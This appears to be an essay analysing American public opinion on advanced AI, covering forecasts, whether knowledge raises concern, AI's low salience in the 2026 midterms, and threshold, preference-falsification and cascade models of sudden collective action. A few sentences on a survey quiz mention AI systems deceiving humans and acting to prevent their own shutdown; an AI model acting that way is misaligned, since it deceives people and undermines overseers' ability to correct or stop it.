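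The institute's milestone is easier in one way and harder in another. It requires AI to beat a 90th-percentile accountant, for example, rather than the best accountant in the world. But it also requires success in every such occupation, so one profession that AI is slow to master could delay it for years, while "virtually all tasks" allows a few exceptions. The institute also polled its panel in April and May, while the AI Futures Project relied mainly on a newer estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Still, wording and six months of news probably can't explain a difference of about twenty years. Economists who reviewed Anthropic's model disagreed in a similar way. Some regarded its most extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought its most modest one understated what was already visible in the data.

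A worker who expects AI to be able to do 28% of her job by 2030 would therefore seem sensible to many of the institute's experts and badly misinformed to the AI Futures Project. Her disagreement with one group of specialists doesn't clearly show ignorance, since another group agrees with her.

Whoever is right about the date, the public can still understand too little in two ways. One is being wrong about what AI can already do. Bryson Gillette found that just under half of Americans could accurately assess AI's ability to deceive humans, and even fewer knew it could act to prevent its own shutdown. These questions have correct answers now, but the answers go out of date. The 2025 quiz counted running a successful company as something AI could not do, and a later quiz may have to change that answer. Pollsters can fall behind as well. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*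 (2026) asked in late November whether AI would one day outdo the best human mathematicians, although AI had already solved problems that they could not.

The other way is being too sure. Suppose a careful reader trusts the institute's panel four times as much as the AI Futures Project, which gives the project a weight of 0.2. If we use 50%, the middle of the project's range, and assume the panel sees no chance of such a breakthrough before 2028, the reader should put the chance at 0.2 × 50%, or 10%. Someone who has never considered the possibility is overlooking a 10% chance of an enormous change, which is a mistake even if the change never comes.

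The Nobel question cannot detect this kind of mistake. Someone who puts the chance of such a discovery by 2030 at 45% and someone who puts it at 1% would presumably both count as not expecting one. The survey could produce a gap as wide as 39% against 91% even if most of the public were near 45% and most of the staff near 60%. Pollsters would have to ask people for probabilities to detect the mistake.

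Premise 1 of the argument, that most people underrate what advanced AI may soon do, is easier to defend as a claim about odds. It then holds if the public gives too little weight to the chance of rapid progress, even if rapid progress is unlikely. But premise 2, that events will correct people, still depends on which forecasters are right. If the institute's median expert is right, Americans will have more than twenty years to get used to each advance.

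### Whether people who know more worry more

People who promote a new technology often assume that the public opposes it because they don't know the facts, and that opposition will fade once they do. Researchers who study attitudes to science call this the deficit model. If it were right about AI, the best-informed people would be the least worried.

Results from the quiz in the Future of Life Institute's survey suggest the opposite. Bryson Gillette sorted respondents into high scorers (at least 12 of 16 correct, 24% of the sample), moderate scorers (8 to 11, 61%) and low scorers (7 or fewer, 15%). Respondents then read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that far exceed the best humans at virtually all mental work. Among high scorers, 79% said possible human extinction was a good reason not to develop such systems, compared with 65% of moderate scorers and 48% of low scorers.

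People who described themselves as more experienced with AI tended to have the opposite attitude. Support for unrestricted development was highest among people who work in AI, at 52%, and was 46% among those claiming advanced or expert knowledge. It was 39% among daily users, technology workers and the low scorers. Anyone relying only on self-rated knowledge would have concluded that knowledge makes people more favorable to AI. The pattern is reversed for genetically modified food, whose strongest opponents tend to overrate what they know.

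*What Does the Public Think About AI?* (Dreksler, Law and colleagues, 2025) reviewed earlier surveys, mainly from North America and Europe, and concluded that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic but can also be more concerned about particular risks. The high scorers fit that description, since 91% of them called curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI, compared with 68% of low scorers.

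That pattern could mean that high scorers simply have firmer opinions about everything. Across the six benefits of superhuman AI that the survey listed, high scorers were on average about 8 points more likely than low scorers to see a good reason to develop it. Across the six risks, they were about 25 points more likely to see a good reason not to. Firmer opinions in general might explain the first gap, but not most of the second.

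Part of the remaining gap may come from the quiz, which gave points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to avoid being shut down. Anyone who knows those facts has reason to worry, and someone who knew only that AI recommends films and translates text would score lower and worry less. The quiz therefore measures familiarity with AI's dangers as well as general knowledge of AI. A fairer test would compare people's concern with their scores on the harmless questions alone.

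Even a perfect quiz would not show that knowledge causes concern. Worried people may go looking for information, and 59% of high scorers said they often thought about AI's long-term effects. Age and education could also explain the link. Nearly half of the high scorers were 55 or over, while low scorers were more often young and 78% of them had no degree. Older Americans worry more about AI in general, so some of the link may reflect age. Low scorers also leaned Republican. Party mattered little in 2025, but Republicans and Democrats have since moved apart on AI, so researchers running a similar quiz today could easily mistake party loyalty for the effect of knowledge.

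Trends over time have the same weakness. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of Americans who call themselves somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI rose from 64% in 2024 to 70% in 2026, and the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026. Both increases appeared in every age group. They don't show that learning about AI made people dislike it, because familiarity also grew while attitudes were warming. The share who saw more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, a period when Dreksler and colleagues found use and awareness of AI growing steadily. Something else must have affected attitudes, such as what the news was about or what AI was doing to people's own jobs.

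Gallup also asked how AI compares with people at various tasks, which is closer to a test of understanding than a self-rating is. Between 2023 and 2026, the share saying AI does worse than people fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI does about as well as a person, and few think it does better. The share expecting AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026. Together, these changes roughly fit the link between capability and unemployment in Anthropic's survey, though Gallup's figures describe the whole population and can't show that the same people changed both opinions.

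Knowing more about AI may not decide whether people support or oppose it. Some of AI's critics assume that people would turn against it if they knew the facts, which is the deficit model's mistake in reverse. Pew's Eileen Yam told Wiblin that the public fears AI will erode core human abilities. A parent who doesn't want a machine to do her son's thinking for him may object more strongly as the machine improves. An AI engineer could agree with her about everything the machine can do and still welcome it.

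If the facts themselves do cause concern, and everyone in Bryson Gillette's survey came to answer as the high scorers did, the share citing extinction as a good reason not to develop superhuman AI would rise from 66% to 79%. That 13-point rise would be large for a poll, but most of the people who then held the view would have held it already.

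## Why widespread concern has ranked low among political priorities

In a May 2026 *Fox News Poll*, 40% of registered voters said it was extremely urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation, and 37% said it was very urgent (Balara, 2026). That same month, fewer than one in 200 Americans named technology when Gallup asked about the country's most important problem. These results are compatible because someone who thinks AI regulation is urgent may feel the same about many other issues. Salience is how AI ranks among those issues, and pollsters' measurements of it vary widely depending on how they ask.

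### How pollsters measure salience

The strictest way to measure the public's priorities is to ask an open question. Between 1 and 19 July 2026, Gallup (2026) telephoned a random sample of 1,200 adults and asked, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Respondents could name more than one. Government and poor leadership came first with 28%, followed by immigration with 12%, and the general state of the economy and the cost of living with 11% each. "Advancement of computers/technology", the category closest to AI, had less than 0.5%, or fewer than six people in the sample.

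Gallup has no separate category for AI, so it may have counted someone who said "AI will take my job" under unemployment. But only 1% named unemployment, so even if all of them were thinking of AI, the total for AI would still be below 2%.

The technology figure was 1% in August and September. It had also been 1% in April, and in a sample of 1,200 a figure that small can vary by more than half a point by chance, so the rise may mean nothing. The September interviews began on the first of the month, so some probably took place before that month's most alarming news about AI. The best evidence for the rest of the autumn comes from surveys around the November elections, where AI also ranked low.

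An issue can affect elections even if few people name it in response to the open question. Only 3% of Gallup's respondents named healthcare in September. But *The Receipts* (Xu, Tang and Smedley, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,000 people who had voted in November, in which healthcare was among the issues that had influenced their choice.

People name AI more often when they have a list to choose from. In *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (2026), Boudreau found that 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in mid-September, more than double the share the previous December. AI still ranked far behind the cost of living and jobs. The share is unlikely to keep doubling every nine months, because a small figure can double without many people changing their minds. At that rate it would reach 64% by March 2028, before the presidential election that McGuire expects AI to dominate.

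Pollsters can also make people choose between two things they want. Balara (2025), in *Fox News Poll*, reported in December that eight in ten voters preferred to develop AI carefully, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly and stay ahead of countries like China. Such a question shows which option people prefer, but not how much they would give up for it. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask voters to choose between a candidate who shares their view on AI and one who shares their view on taxes.

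Ruth, who votes on hospital waiting times, would seem more or less concerned about AI depending on the survey question. She would tell Gallup about the hospitals, might pick AI as the last of several priorities on a list, and would choose careful AI development without hesitating, but she would still vote on waiting times.

### AI in the November 2026 midterms

AI was the main reason for very few votes in the congressional and state elections of 3 November 2026. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan, head of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%, when voters said what drove their vote. About four in ten voters called the economy the country's most important issue and about three in ten chose the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). In another survey just before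 the vote, the economy and living costs also ranked well ahead of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Voters did have clear views on AI. Navigator Research's *The Issues That Built the Blue Wave* (2026) reported that they favoured more regulation against AI's risks by 48 points. If the answers add up to 100%, as they do for the other issues Navigator reports in full, the split was 74% to 26%. The progressive side led by only 36 points on healthcare, although healthcare seems to have influenced far more votes. Navigator is a progressive group and may have worded the questions to suit its side, but Buchanan's Republican firm also found that voters wanted a crackdown on AI companies.

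Some journalists thought AI had mattered more. Chow argued in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) that opposition to data centres helped shape key races and that pro-AI campaign groups struggled to turn their money into victories. PBS News reported in *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia. But the same election gave Democrats their biggest majority in Congress in half a century, so those candidates might have won without mentioning data centres.

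Exit polls reported in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) help reconcile the two accounts. Over half of voters called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one. Most people who opposed having a data centre nearby voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed having one nearby but still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates, so for them at least, party mattered more than data centres.

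An electoral shock over AI would require voters to name it among the main reasons for their vote, and very few did. The rankings may still understate AI's influence, because people can resent it as part of something larger. Andrew Mamo, who advised several campaigns, told Newsweek that voters were angry because they felt "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, not because of any one thing AI was doing. A pollster might record that anger as a complaint about the economy or the government.

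### Why AI has stayed low on the list

AI competes for voters' attention with problems that already hurt them every week, such as high prices, whereas most of the harm they expect from AI is still to come. Gallup's respondents named about 1.3 problems each, so AI can rise in that survey only if people name more problems or stop naming others.

Voters also had little reason to choose between the parties on AI. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported that, in an October survey by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, few Americans thought either party was better at handling AI. Boudreau found in September that many trusted neither party. In the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, Democrats and Republicans were within six points of each other on the main safety proposals. If both candidates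 say much the same about AI, even a voter who cares a lot about it may choose between them on other issues, such as prices.

AI could affect more votes if the parties offer opposing policies on it, even without any rise in public concern. In the AP-NORC survey, about three-quarters of Democrats, but only about half of Republicans, thought AI was developing too fast.

Some people also feel that they can do nothing about AI. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the motorway day and night. But he didn't think he could do anything to control it, and people who believe that have little reason to base their vote on it.

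### The case for and against latent danger

A latent opinion is a view that many people hold but few feel strongly about or act on. American support for regulating AI fits this description well.

On one view, widespread concern that ranks low among priorities is the most dangerous state of public opinion. Campaigners usually have to win over a majority first, which takes years and gives politicians plenty of warning. With AI, a majority is already concerned and only has to start caring more. One frightening event could cause that, and politicians who had seen AI at the bottom of every ranking would be unprepared.

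The effect of a small rise in how important people consider an issue depends on how close they already are to acting. Suppose 70% of a country wants AI regulated, and each of these people will act if they rate the issue's importance at 8 or above on a scale from 0 to 10. If half of them rate it at 7, news that raises everyone's rating by one point will lead 35% of the country to act at once. If their ratings are instead spread evenly from 0 to 7, the same news will lead only about 9% to act. A poll that asked only whether people wanted regulation would find 70% support in both cases.

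The American figures look more like the second case. About 1% name technology as the top problem, 16% pick AI as a priority, and over three-quarters call regulation urgent when a pollster brings it up. Most of the people who call regulation urgent therefore don't seem close to acting on AI, and a small push would probably move only those who already rank it near the top of their priorities.

A large shock, however, can quickly change which problems people name in Gallup's polls. Mentions of war in the Middle East rose from under 0.5% in February 2026 to 8% in April, presumably because of the war with Iran. The share naming any economic problem rose from 31% in December 2007 to 61% the following April, and reached 86% in February 2009. These events affected the whole country and were hard to miss. An AI disaster might be just as visible, but a gradual loss of office jobs might not be.

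The counter-argument is that most widespread but low-priority concerns never become urgent. Americans have argued about the national debt, climate change and guns for decades. Yet in every month from January to September 2026, no more than 3% named the debt as the most important problem, no more than 1% named the environment, and fewer than 0.5% named guns. "Most" is a reasonable guess rather than a finding, because nobody seems to have counted how many such concerns eventually become urgent, and people remember the ones that did. Sudden attention can also fade quickly. The share naming immigration rose from 10% in January 2026 to 20% in February, but was down to 8% by May.

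In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74% of respondents thought AI would become a more important political issue. Even if they are right, the change could take several years, as the steady rise in Boudreau's figures suggests, and politicians would have time to respond. Whether people who start to care also act together depends on what they see others doing.

### What an activated public would ask for

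If most Americans began to vote or campaign on AI, they would probably demand slower development. When Quinnipiac offered respondents four options for the pace of development in September 2026, 47% chose to slow it down and 30% chose to stop it pending a safety evaluation. CBS News found in the same month that Americans wanted to slow AI but not stop it. In the AP-NORC survey, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

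Support for stopping looks much larger when people can agree to several proposals at once. In the survey for the Future of Life Institute (2025) that included the AI quiz, just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, and nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. These figures total well over 100%, so more than a third of respondents must have supported both. Many of them may have wanted more caution and agreed to any proposal that offered it.

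The AI Policy Institute required people to choose one policy from each pair it presented. One option was a temporary ban on AI systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proved them safe.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |
| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |

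The institute campaigns on AI policy and used an opt-in panel, so its exact percentages are uncertain. It found that 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. Pew's random sample that month found a much smaller gap between young and old. But the difference between 63% and 21% support for the same ban is too large for the panel to explain, so most people who choose a ban over no regulation evidently don't want a ban for its own sake.

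Most of these demands are not very disruptive. Governments already require safety tests for drugs and aircraft, and a law that did the same for AI would be strict but ordinary. Some people who run AI companies support even the demand to slow down. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that by March 2026, 74% of Americans thought the government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI, up from 69% a year earlier. Those Americans could get much of what they want through normal legislation.

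The 30% who want to stop would ask for something much more drastic, an emergency moratorium that would immediately affect investors and many employers. The forced choices suggest that this demand could spread beyond the minority if legislators had written no standards, even though the public prefers standards to a ban. That supports McGuire's warning about delay.

The respondents in all these surveys were not in the middle of a crisis. After a disaster, they might want more than they say they want now.

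### Whether safety advocates should raise AI's salience

In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht argues that trying to make voters care more about AI is usually a bad bet for people who want stricter rules. He thinks that once AI becomes a major political issue, policy will follow the public mood, with little regard for the merits of any particular rule.

Part of Leicht's reasoning is that AI's effects are hard to trace. Its benefits may arrive as slightly faster growth or a new drug, and few people will credit AI for either, while anyone can see a closed office. Once AI is the accepted explanation for lost jobs, people will also blame it for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians will fit AI into campaigns they were already running. His example is Sanders, who has long attacked corporate power and now calls for a pause. In Leicht's view, safety advocates who helped get Sanders involved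 won publicity for a badly designed proposal with almost no chance of becoming law.

Leicht worries most about policies that have to be precise, such as international treaties and safety rules for the most powerful models. Heavy-handed rules might lead companies to use their best models only inside their own laboratories, where the public would have even less influence over them. He would prefer experts and industry to settle such rules quietly before voters take much notice. But he thinks governments are unlikely to redistribute large sums to displaced workers without public pressure, and that people who consider catastrophe very likely may reasonably accept the gamble of involving the public.

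AI companies might refuse to compromise while the public is paying little attention. Leicht grants that it would then be rational to make AI a more prominent political issue, but he hopes that the prospect of a public backlash will persuade companies to negotiate earlier. That hope looks weaker after an election in which AI drove about 1% of votes, though local votes against data centres may have worried the companies more. He also admits that delaying the public's say troubles him, but he argues that elected representatives should have a chance to act first and that voters can judge the results afterwards.

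*Public anti-AI sentiment can be useful*, a forum post, argues that Americans already dislike AI and that the "bottleneck" is low salience. It holds that greater public concern would help even without mass protest or a national ban. Employees who knew of dangerous work would be more willing to speak out because they would expect public support. Companies would make promises that activists, investors and regulators could later use against them, much as ExxonMobil published climate risk reports in 2018 after years of resistance. Local and state governments would add obstacles, as San Francisco and Boston did when they banned facial recognition. Even from measures that failed, companies would learn that stricter ones might follow.

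The author concedes that the strategy could backfire. Fear of AI can turn into fear of losing a race with China, or lead companies to advertise concern for safety without changing what they do. One reader objected that ill-informed attacks on AI art had already driven people to join a forum for supporters of faster AI development. The author replied that the forum had only about 13,000 members, compared with 3.7 million on a broader forum about AI.

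Leicht and the forum author agree that public pressure works better for blocking things than for designing them. Leicht points out that a coalition with little else in common defeated proposals to stop states from regulating AI. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what would make AI safer. Blunt public pressure could help if slower development is valuable in itself, but if safety depends on the details of testing and oversight, it might produce a law that gets those details wrong.

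Ignorance also plays a different role in Leicht's account than in premise 3. People who misunderstand AI are more likely to blame it for the wrong things, though they may not react more strongly than others. Suppose a recession unrelated to AI began in 2027, and voters who had heard years of warnings about automation assumed AI was the cause. Congress might then rush through a severe law against AI that neither brought back the lost jobs nor made the most dangerous systems safer.

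## How private worry can turn into sudden collective action

Premise 4 of the argument is that many people will act at about the same time. They could do so without influencing one another. In the sociologist Max Weber's example, people in a street put up their umbrellas at the same time when a shower starts because they are all getting wet. If AI wiped out millions of jobs in a month, people might likewise react to the job losses themselves rather than to each other. But few Americans rank AI among their main concerns, so it matters whether a smaller event could also set off a large reaction. Sociologists and economists have shown how it could, if people decide what to do partly by watching each other. In most of their models, not knowing what other people think matters much more than not understanding the technology.

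### Thresholds

*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes 100 people in a square where a riot might break out. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. People join when it starts to look worthwhile, so their thresholds depend on how angry they are and how much they fear arrest. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window without waiting for anyone else, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two are enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 have joined.

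If the person whose threshold is 1 is replaced by someone whose threshold is 2, the window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51, a difference too small for any opinion poll to detect. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker.

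Let F(x) be the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. If a share r(t) has joined at one moment, the share at the next moment is r(t + 1) = F(r(t)), and the riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter applied this rule to crowds of 100 whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people end up rioting when the standard deviation is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does when it is just above, because the wider spread includes a few more people willing to join early.

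Chance also affects whether a riot spreads. Suppose thresholds in a city range evenly from 0% to 99%, and crowds of 100 gather at random. About 37% of those crowds will have nobody with a threshold of 0, and another 14% will have one person who starts but nobody with the 1% threshold needed to follow. So about half of the crowds will produce at most one rioter. Friendships also change the result. When Granovetter's team simulated the evenly spread crowd and gave extra weight to friends' behaviour, the most common outcome was a single rioter.

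Two countries with the same knowledge of AI and the same level of worry could therefore react in opposite ways, and so could one country in two separate months. Learning more about AI might lower a person's threshold by making action seem urgent, or raise it by making action seem hopeless. Either way, what a few hundred potential organisers learn may matter more than what the average voter learns. A large turnout would not prove that most participants felt strongly. Granovetter cites interviews with delinquent boys, most of whom didn't particularly want to break the law but went along because they would have lost status by refusing.

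### Opinions that people hide

People can respond only to what they see others doing, and they often can't see what others think. The economist Timur Kuran studied preference falsification, in which social pressure leads people to state views in public that differ from their private ones. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) uses it to explain why the French, Russian and Iranian revolutions surprised almost everyone. In early 1917, Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that men of his age would not live to see Russia's great explosion. In 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fled, a CIA study found his position very secure. Even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution against the Shah, privately doubted in the spring of 1978 that it would succeed.

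In Kuran's model, each person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. The rewards for joining the opposition grow with its expected size, so people who privately hate the government may all support it in public because each expects the others to. In one of his examples, a fifth of the population wholly agrees with the opposition, but nobody says so. If people came to believe that the opposition's support was above 15%, the boldest would join it, their example would bring in others, and soon everyone would switch sides.

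In Kuran's model, a rise in private discontent can prepare the way for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. Kuran cites research by Snyder and Tilly, who found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence in France from 1830 to 1960. This is a problem for the argument about AI, which goes from many people changing their minds to many people acting. In the model, something must also change what people expect of each other, or make it safer to speak. The Shah himself may have made it safer when he gave the press more freedom.

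Sociologists call it pluralistic ignorance when many people share a view but wrongly believe that most others don't. Kuran's citizens could correct this mistake by polling one another, but polls take time and money, and most of the benefit would go to other people.

### Leipzig in 1989

The 1989 protests in Leipzig, East Germany, show how quickly people can lose their reluctance to act. The regime had crushed a revolt by 500,000 people in 1953, and the country had no mass demonstrations for the next 36 years. In the summer of 1989, tens of thousands of people left for the West through neighbouring countries. Deutschlandmuseum's *The SED hates Mondays!* reports about 1,200 people at St Nicholas Church on 4 September. By 2 October there were up to 20,000 demonstrators, according to Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 2, 1989*.

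| Monday in 1989 | Estimated turnout |
|---|---|
| 4 September | 1,200 |
| 2 October | up to 20,000 |
| 9 October | at least 70,000 |
| 16 October | 120,000 |
| 23 October | 250,000 |
| 6 November | over 300,000 |

The figures for 9 and 16 October come from Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, and the next figure comes from German History in Documents and Images' *Monday Demonstration in Leipzig (October 23, 1989)*. The peak figure comes from political scientist Susanne Lohmann's *Why Did the East Germans Rebel?* (1997). The Berlin Wall fell a few days after the peak.

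On 9 October, the authorities had 8,000 members of the security forces waiting but withdrew them because the crowd was so large. After that, anyone thinking of joining knew that tens of thousands of others were willing to march and that the police had let them. Dale reports in *Who were 'the people'?* that one protester recalled walking into a crowd alone and seeing police but feeling no fear.

Lohmann (1994), in *The Dynamics of Informational Cascades*, studied 42 Monday demonstrations that took place in five cycles between 1989 and 1991. She interprets the turnout as revealing hidden information about the regime as well as its opponents. If she is right, ignorance of the underlying problem can matter too. For example, an office worker who knows only that AI has replaced two colleagues may think the problem is local until she sees a march of people who have had the same experience.

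Researchers disagree about why individuals took the risk of marching when one more marcher hardly affects the result. *Origins of a Spontaneous Revolution* (Opp, Voss and Gern, 1995) reports a 1990 survey of 1,300 Leipzig residents, which found that political discontent was a major cause of taking part, while economic discontent was not. Many respondents said their own actions had made a difference, and the researchers thought people had joined because they overestimated their influence. Lohmann objected that the respondents already knew the revolution had succeeded when they answered.

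She also showed that people need not overestimate anything. Suppose ten people can topple a regime if at least three revolt. Success is worth 1 to each of them, and each would suffer a private loss from revolting, anywhere from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. A person should join if her loss is smaller than the chance that exactly two of the other nine join, since only then does her joining change the outcome. If each person joins with probability c, that chance is 36c²(1 − c)⁷, and expectations match behaviour only when it equals c. There are three solutions. In one, everyone expects nobody to revolt, and nobody does. In another, each person joins with a probability of 3.6%, and the revolt succeeds less than once in 200 attempts. In the last, each joins with a probability of 28%, and it succeeds 57% of the time. All three are possible with the same people, losses and value of success, depending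 on what people expect of one another.

Opp replied that the model made unrealistic assumptions and had no empirical input, and that the surveys revealed much more about what the protesters thought. He has a point about realism, since ten people choosing at once are not much like a city watching the crowd grow week by week. But it is hard to use his survey to separate what people believed in October 1989 from what they believed a year later.

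### Copying people who seem to know

People also follow others because they assume the others know something. When people do this so much that they ignore their own information, the result is an informational cascade, which Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) studied in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*.

Suppose people decide in turn whether to sign a petition against a new AI system, which is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Each has a private impression of the system that is right 70% of the time. They can see who has signed, but not why, and they want to sign only if the system is more likely to be dangerous than harmless. Amina thinks it is dangerous and signs. Ben then signs too. He would do so if he agreed with her. If he disagreed, the two impressions would cancel out and he would decide by tossing a coin.

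Carla thinks the system is harmless. Her impression cancels out Amina's, so she has only Ben's signature to go on. He would have signed with a probability of 85% if the system were dangerous and 65% if it were harmless, so the chance of danger is 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.65), or about 57%. Carla therefore signs against her own impression. Dev, who is next, realises that she would have signed whatever she thought, so he learns nothing from her signature. He is in the same position as she was and signs too, and so does everyone after him, which means that ten thousand signatures could depend on just Amina's impression and Ben's coin toss.

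After two people, there is a 59.5% chance the group has settled on the right answer, a 19.5% chance it has settled on the wrong one, and a 21% chance it is still undecided and effectively starts again. The group ends up wrong about 25% of the time, which is not much better than the 30% for one person alone. If thousands of people pooled their impressions instead, they would almost never be wrong.

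If each person's impression is right only 55% of the time, the group ends up wrong 43% of the time, compared with 6% when each person is right 90% of the time. But cascades also tend to start sooner in the better-informed group. After two people, the probability that one has begun is 91%, compared with 75% in the poorly informed group. So in this model, ignorance makes a mistaken cascade more likely, but it doesn't make cascades in general larger or faster, which premise 3 would require.

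Cascades also break easily because they rest on little information. A public announcement can break one even if it is slightly less reliable than one person's impression. Bikhchandani and his co-authors describe a New Mexico village where 60% of growers had adopted a new hybrid corn by 1947, but only 3% were still using it two years later, after the villagers decided it tasted worse. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the theory nearly three decades after the original paper and still described cascades as error-prone and fragile. A movement against AI that grew this way might disappear before a legislature had finished debating its demands. But real campaigners usually give reasons, and people who hear each other's reasons can correct mistakes they would repeat if they saw only signatures.

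### Beliefs that gain strength from repetition

People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, argue that this habit can combine with social pressure to produce an availability cascade, in which repeating a belief makes it seem more plausible, which leads people to repeat it more. One of their main cases is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State with buried chemical waste. Imagine that two residents call the area deadly. A third doubts it but agrees aloud to avoid seeming callous. A fourth hears all three and becomes sincerely alarmed, though she would have stayed calm if she had known about the third's doubts.

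Kuran and Sunstein class the alarm over Love Canal as a costly error, and they propose reforms to limit the harm from such scares. But they also say that such campaigns often do good by drawing attention to neglected problems, and that the media can leave people ignorant of a real danger by not covering it. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, made the same point about an Anthropic researcher's viral resignation that September, arguing that a cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether the warning is true.

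Kuran and Sunstein think a false belief can spread this way only if most people have little reliable information of their own, though people who know a lot may remain unmoved. People are also calmer about a risk when they know what they would have to give up to avoid it, which is why Americans keep driving and having X-rays despite well-publicised risks. Someone who uses AI every day would probably see the drawbacks of a ban at once, but someone who never uses it might think there are none. So not knowing what AI is good for could make a rash reaction more likely, even among people who understand its dangers.

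A cascade may also stop at the edge of a community whose members mostly listen to one another. That may be happening in the United States, where liberals have become more worried about extinction but conservatives have not.

### How much opinion about AI is hidden

Kuran's explanation works for dictatorships because people there have strong reasons to hide what they think. Americans seem to state their worries about AI freely. Most told Quinnipiac's telephone interviewers that they were concerned about extinction. The head of a leading AI company has said publicly that AI is dangerous, so an ordinary voter has little reason to expect punishment for agreeing. Pollsters also publish new results every month, so Americans can find out what others think, which people in Kuran's dictatorships had no practical way to do.

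Elections are another test, because Kuran defines a private preference as the position a person would take in a secret ballot. In November 2026, very few Americans chose a candidate mainly because of AI. They were voting on candidates rather than AI policies, so the result doesn't measure how many of them were worried. But it gives no sign of a large group desperate to act on AI that only needed privacy to do so.

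The best evidence on pluralistic ignorance would come from asking people to guess what others think about AI and comparing their guesses with what others actually think. The main American polls instead ask people for their own views, though a few survey questions come close. Most respondents to the AI Policy Institute's survey expected AI to become more important politically, so they evidently didn't think they were alone in noticing it. Those who told King's College London that they expected civil unrest were also predicting what others would do. Neither survey measures whether people misjudge how many others are worried.

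Some people may still be hiding their opinions. Rethink Priorities mentioned the fear of sounding silly, and employees also have jobs to protect. If a manager is proud of a new AI system, thirty employees may each praise it in meetings and dread it at home. Granovetter expected teachers without secure jobs to have higher thresholds for striking than those with tenure, and the same presumably applies to office workers who think AI could replace them. Republican politicians may also be keeping quiet, since President Trump has dismissed warnings that many of his voters take seriously.

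People might also know that others are worried but underestimate how many would act. *Wenn Du gehst, geh ich auch!*, a simulation study of how mass movements form, found that societies with lower mobility consistently underestimate the potential for political change. It also found that critics of a system come to rate that potential higher than less discontented people do. A pollster could look for this gap by asking half of a random sample whether they would join a march about AI, and the other half what share of people they think would join. If 15% said they would march and the average guess was 3%, one well-attended march might persuade many more people to join the next one. But saying yes to a pollster is easier than marching, and many of the 15% would stay at home.

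### Prediction and organisation

These models explain revolts afterwards much better than they predict them. Slee (2012), in *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, noted how prominent the models became in debates about the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in late 2010. By then, people already knew which protests had grown. Kuran's theory implies that prediction will usually fail, because people hide the facts a forecaster needs. After a revolution, those people have good reason to talk about their old grievances and to exaggerate how early they changed sides, so the outcome starts to look inevitable.

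Thresholds are hard to measure before people act, but Granovetter describes one attempt to use them for prediction. David Dozier had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first used birth control. He used 18 villages to work out how a woman's circumstances related to her threshold, then predicted behavior in the other five. His predictions were worse than those from ordinary statistical methods when his equations explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, and far better when they explained more than half, although some of the facts he relied on could not have been known in advance. A forecaster would need a similar record of who joined earlier protests, and in what order, to predict AI protests this way. Without one, a forecaster can use the models to show that a sudden mass reaction is possible, but not to justify putting its probability at 5% rather than 50%.

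Opinion also needs some organisation before it can become action. A small congregation had been meeting at St Nicholas Church in Leipzig every Monday since the early 1980s, so the city's marches were less spontaneous than they look from turnout figures alone. The Los Angeles Times' *70,000 Join Protests in E. Germany* (1989) reported that most of the country's growing demonstrations had started with a few peace groups, churches and other organisations. In Iran, Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to convince people that the Shah was finished.

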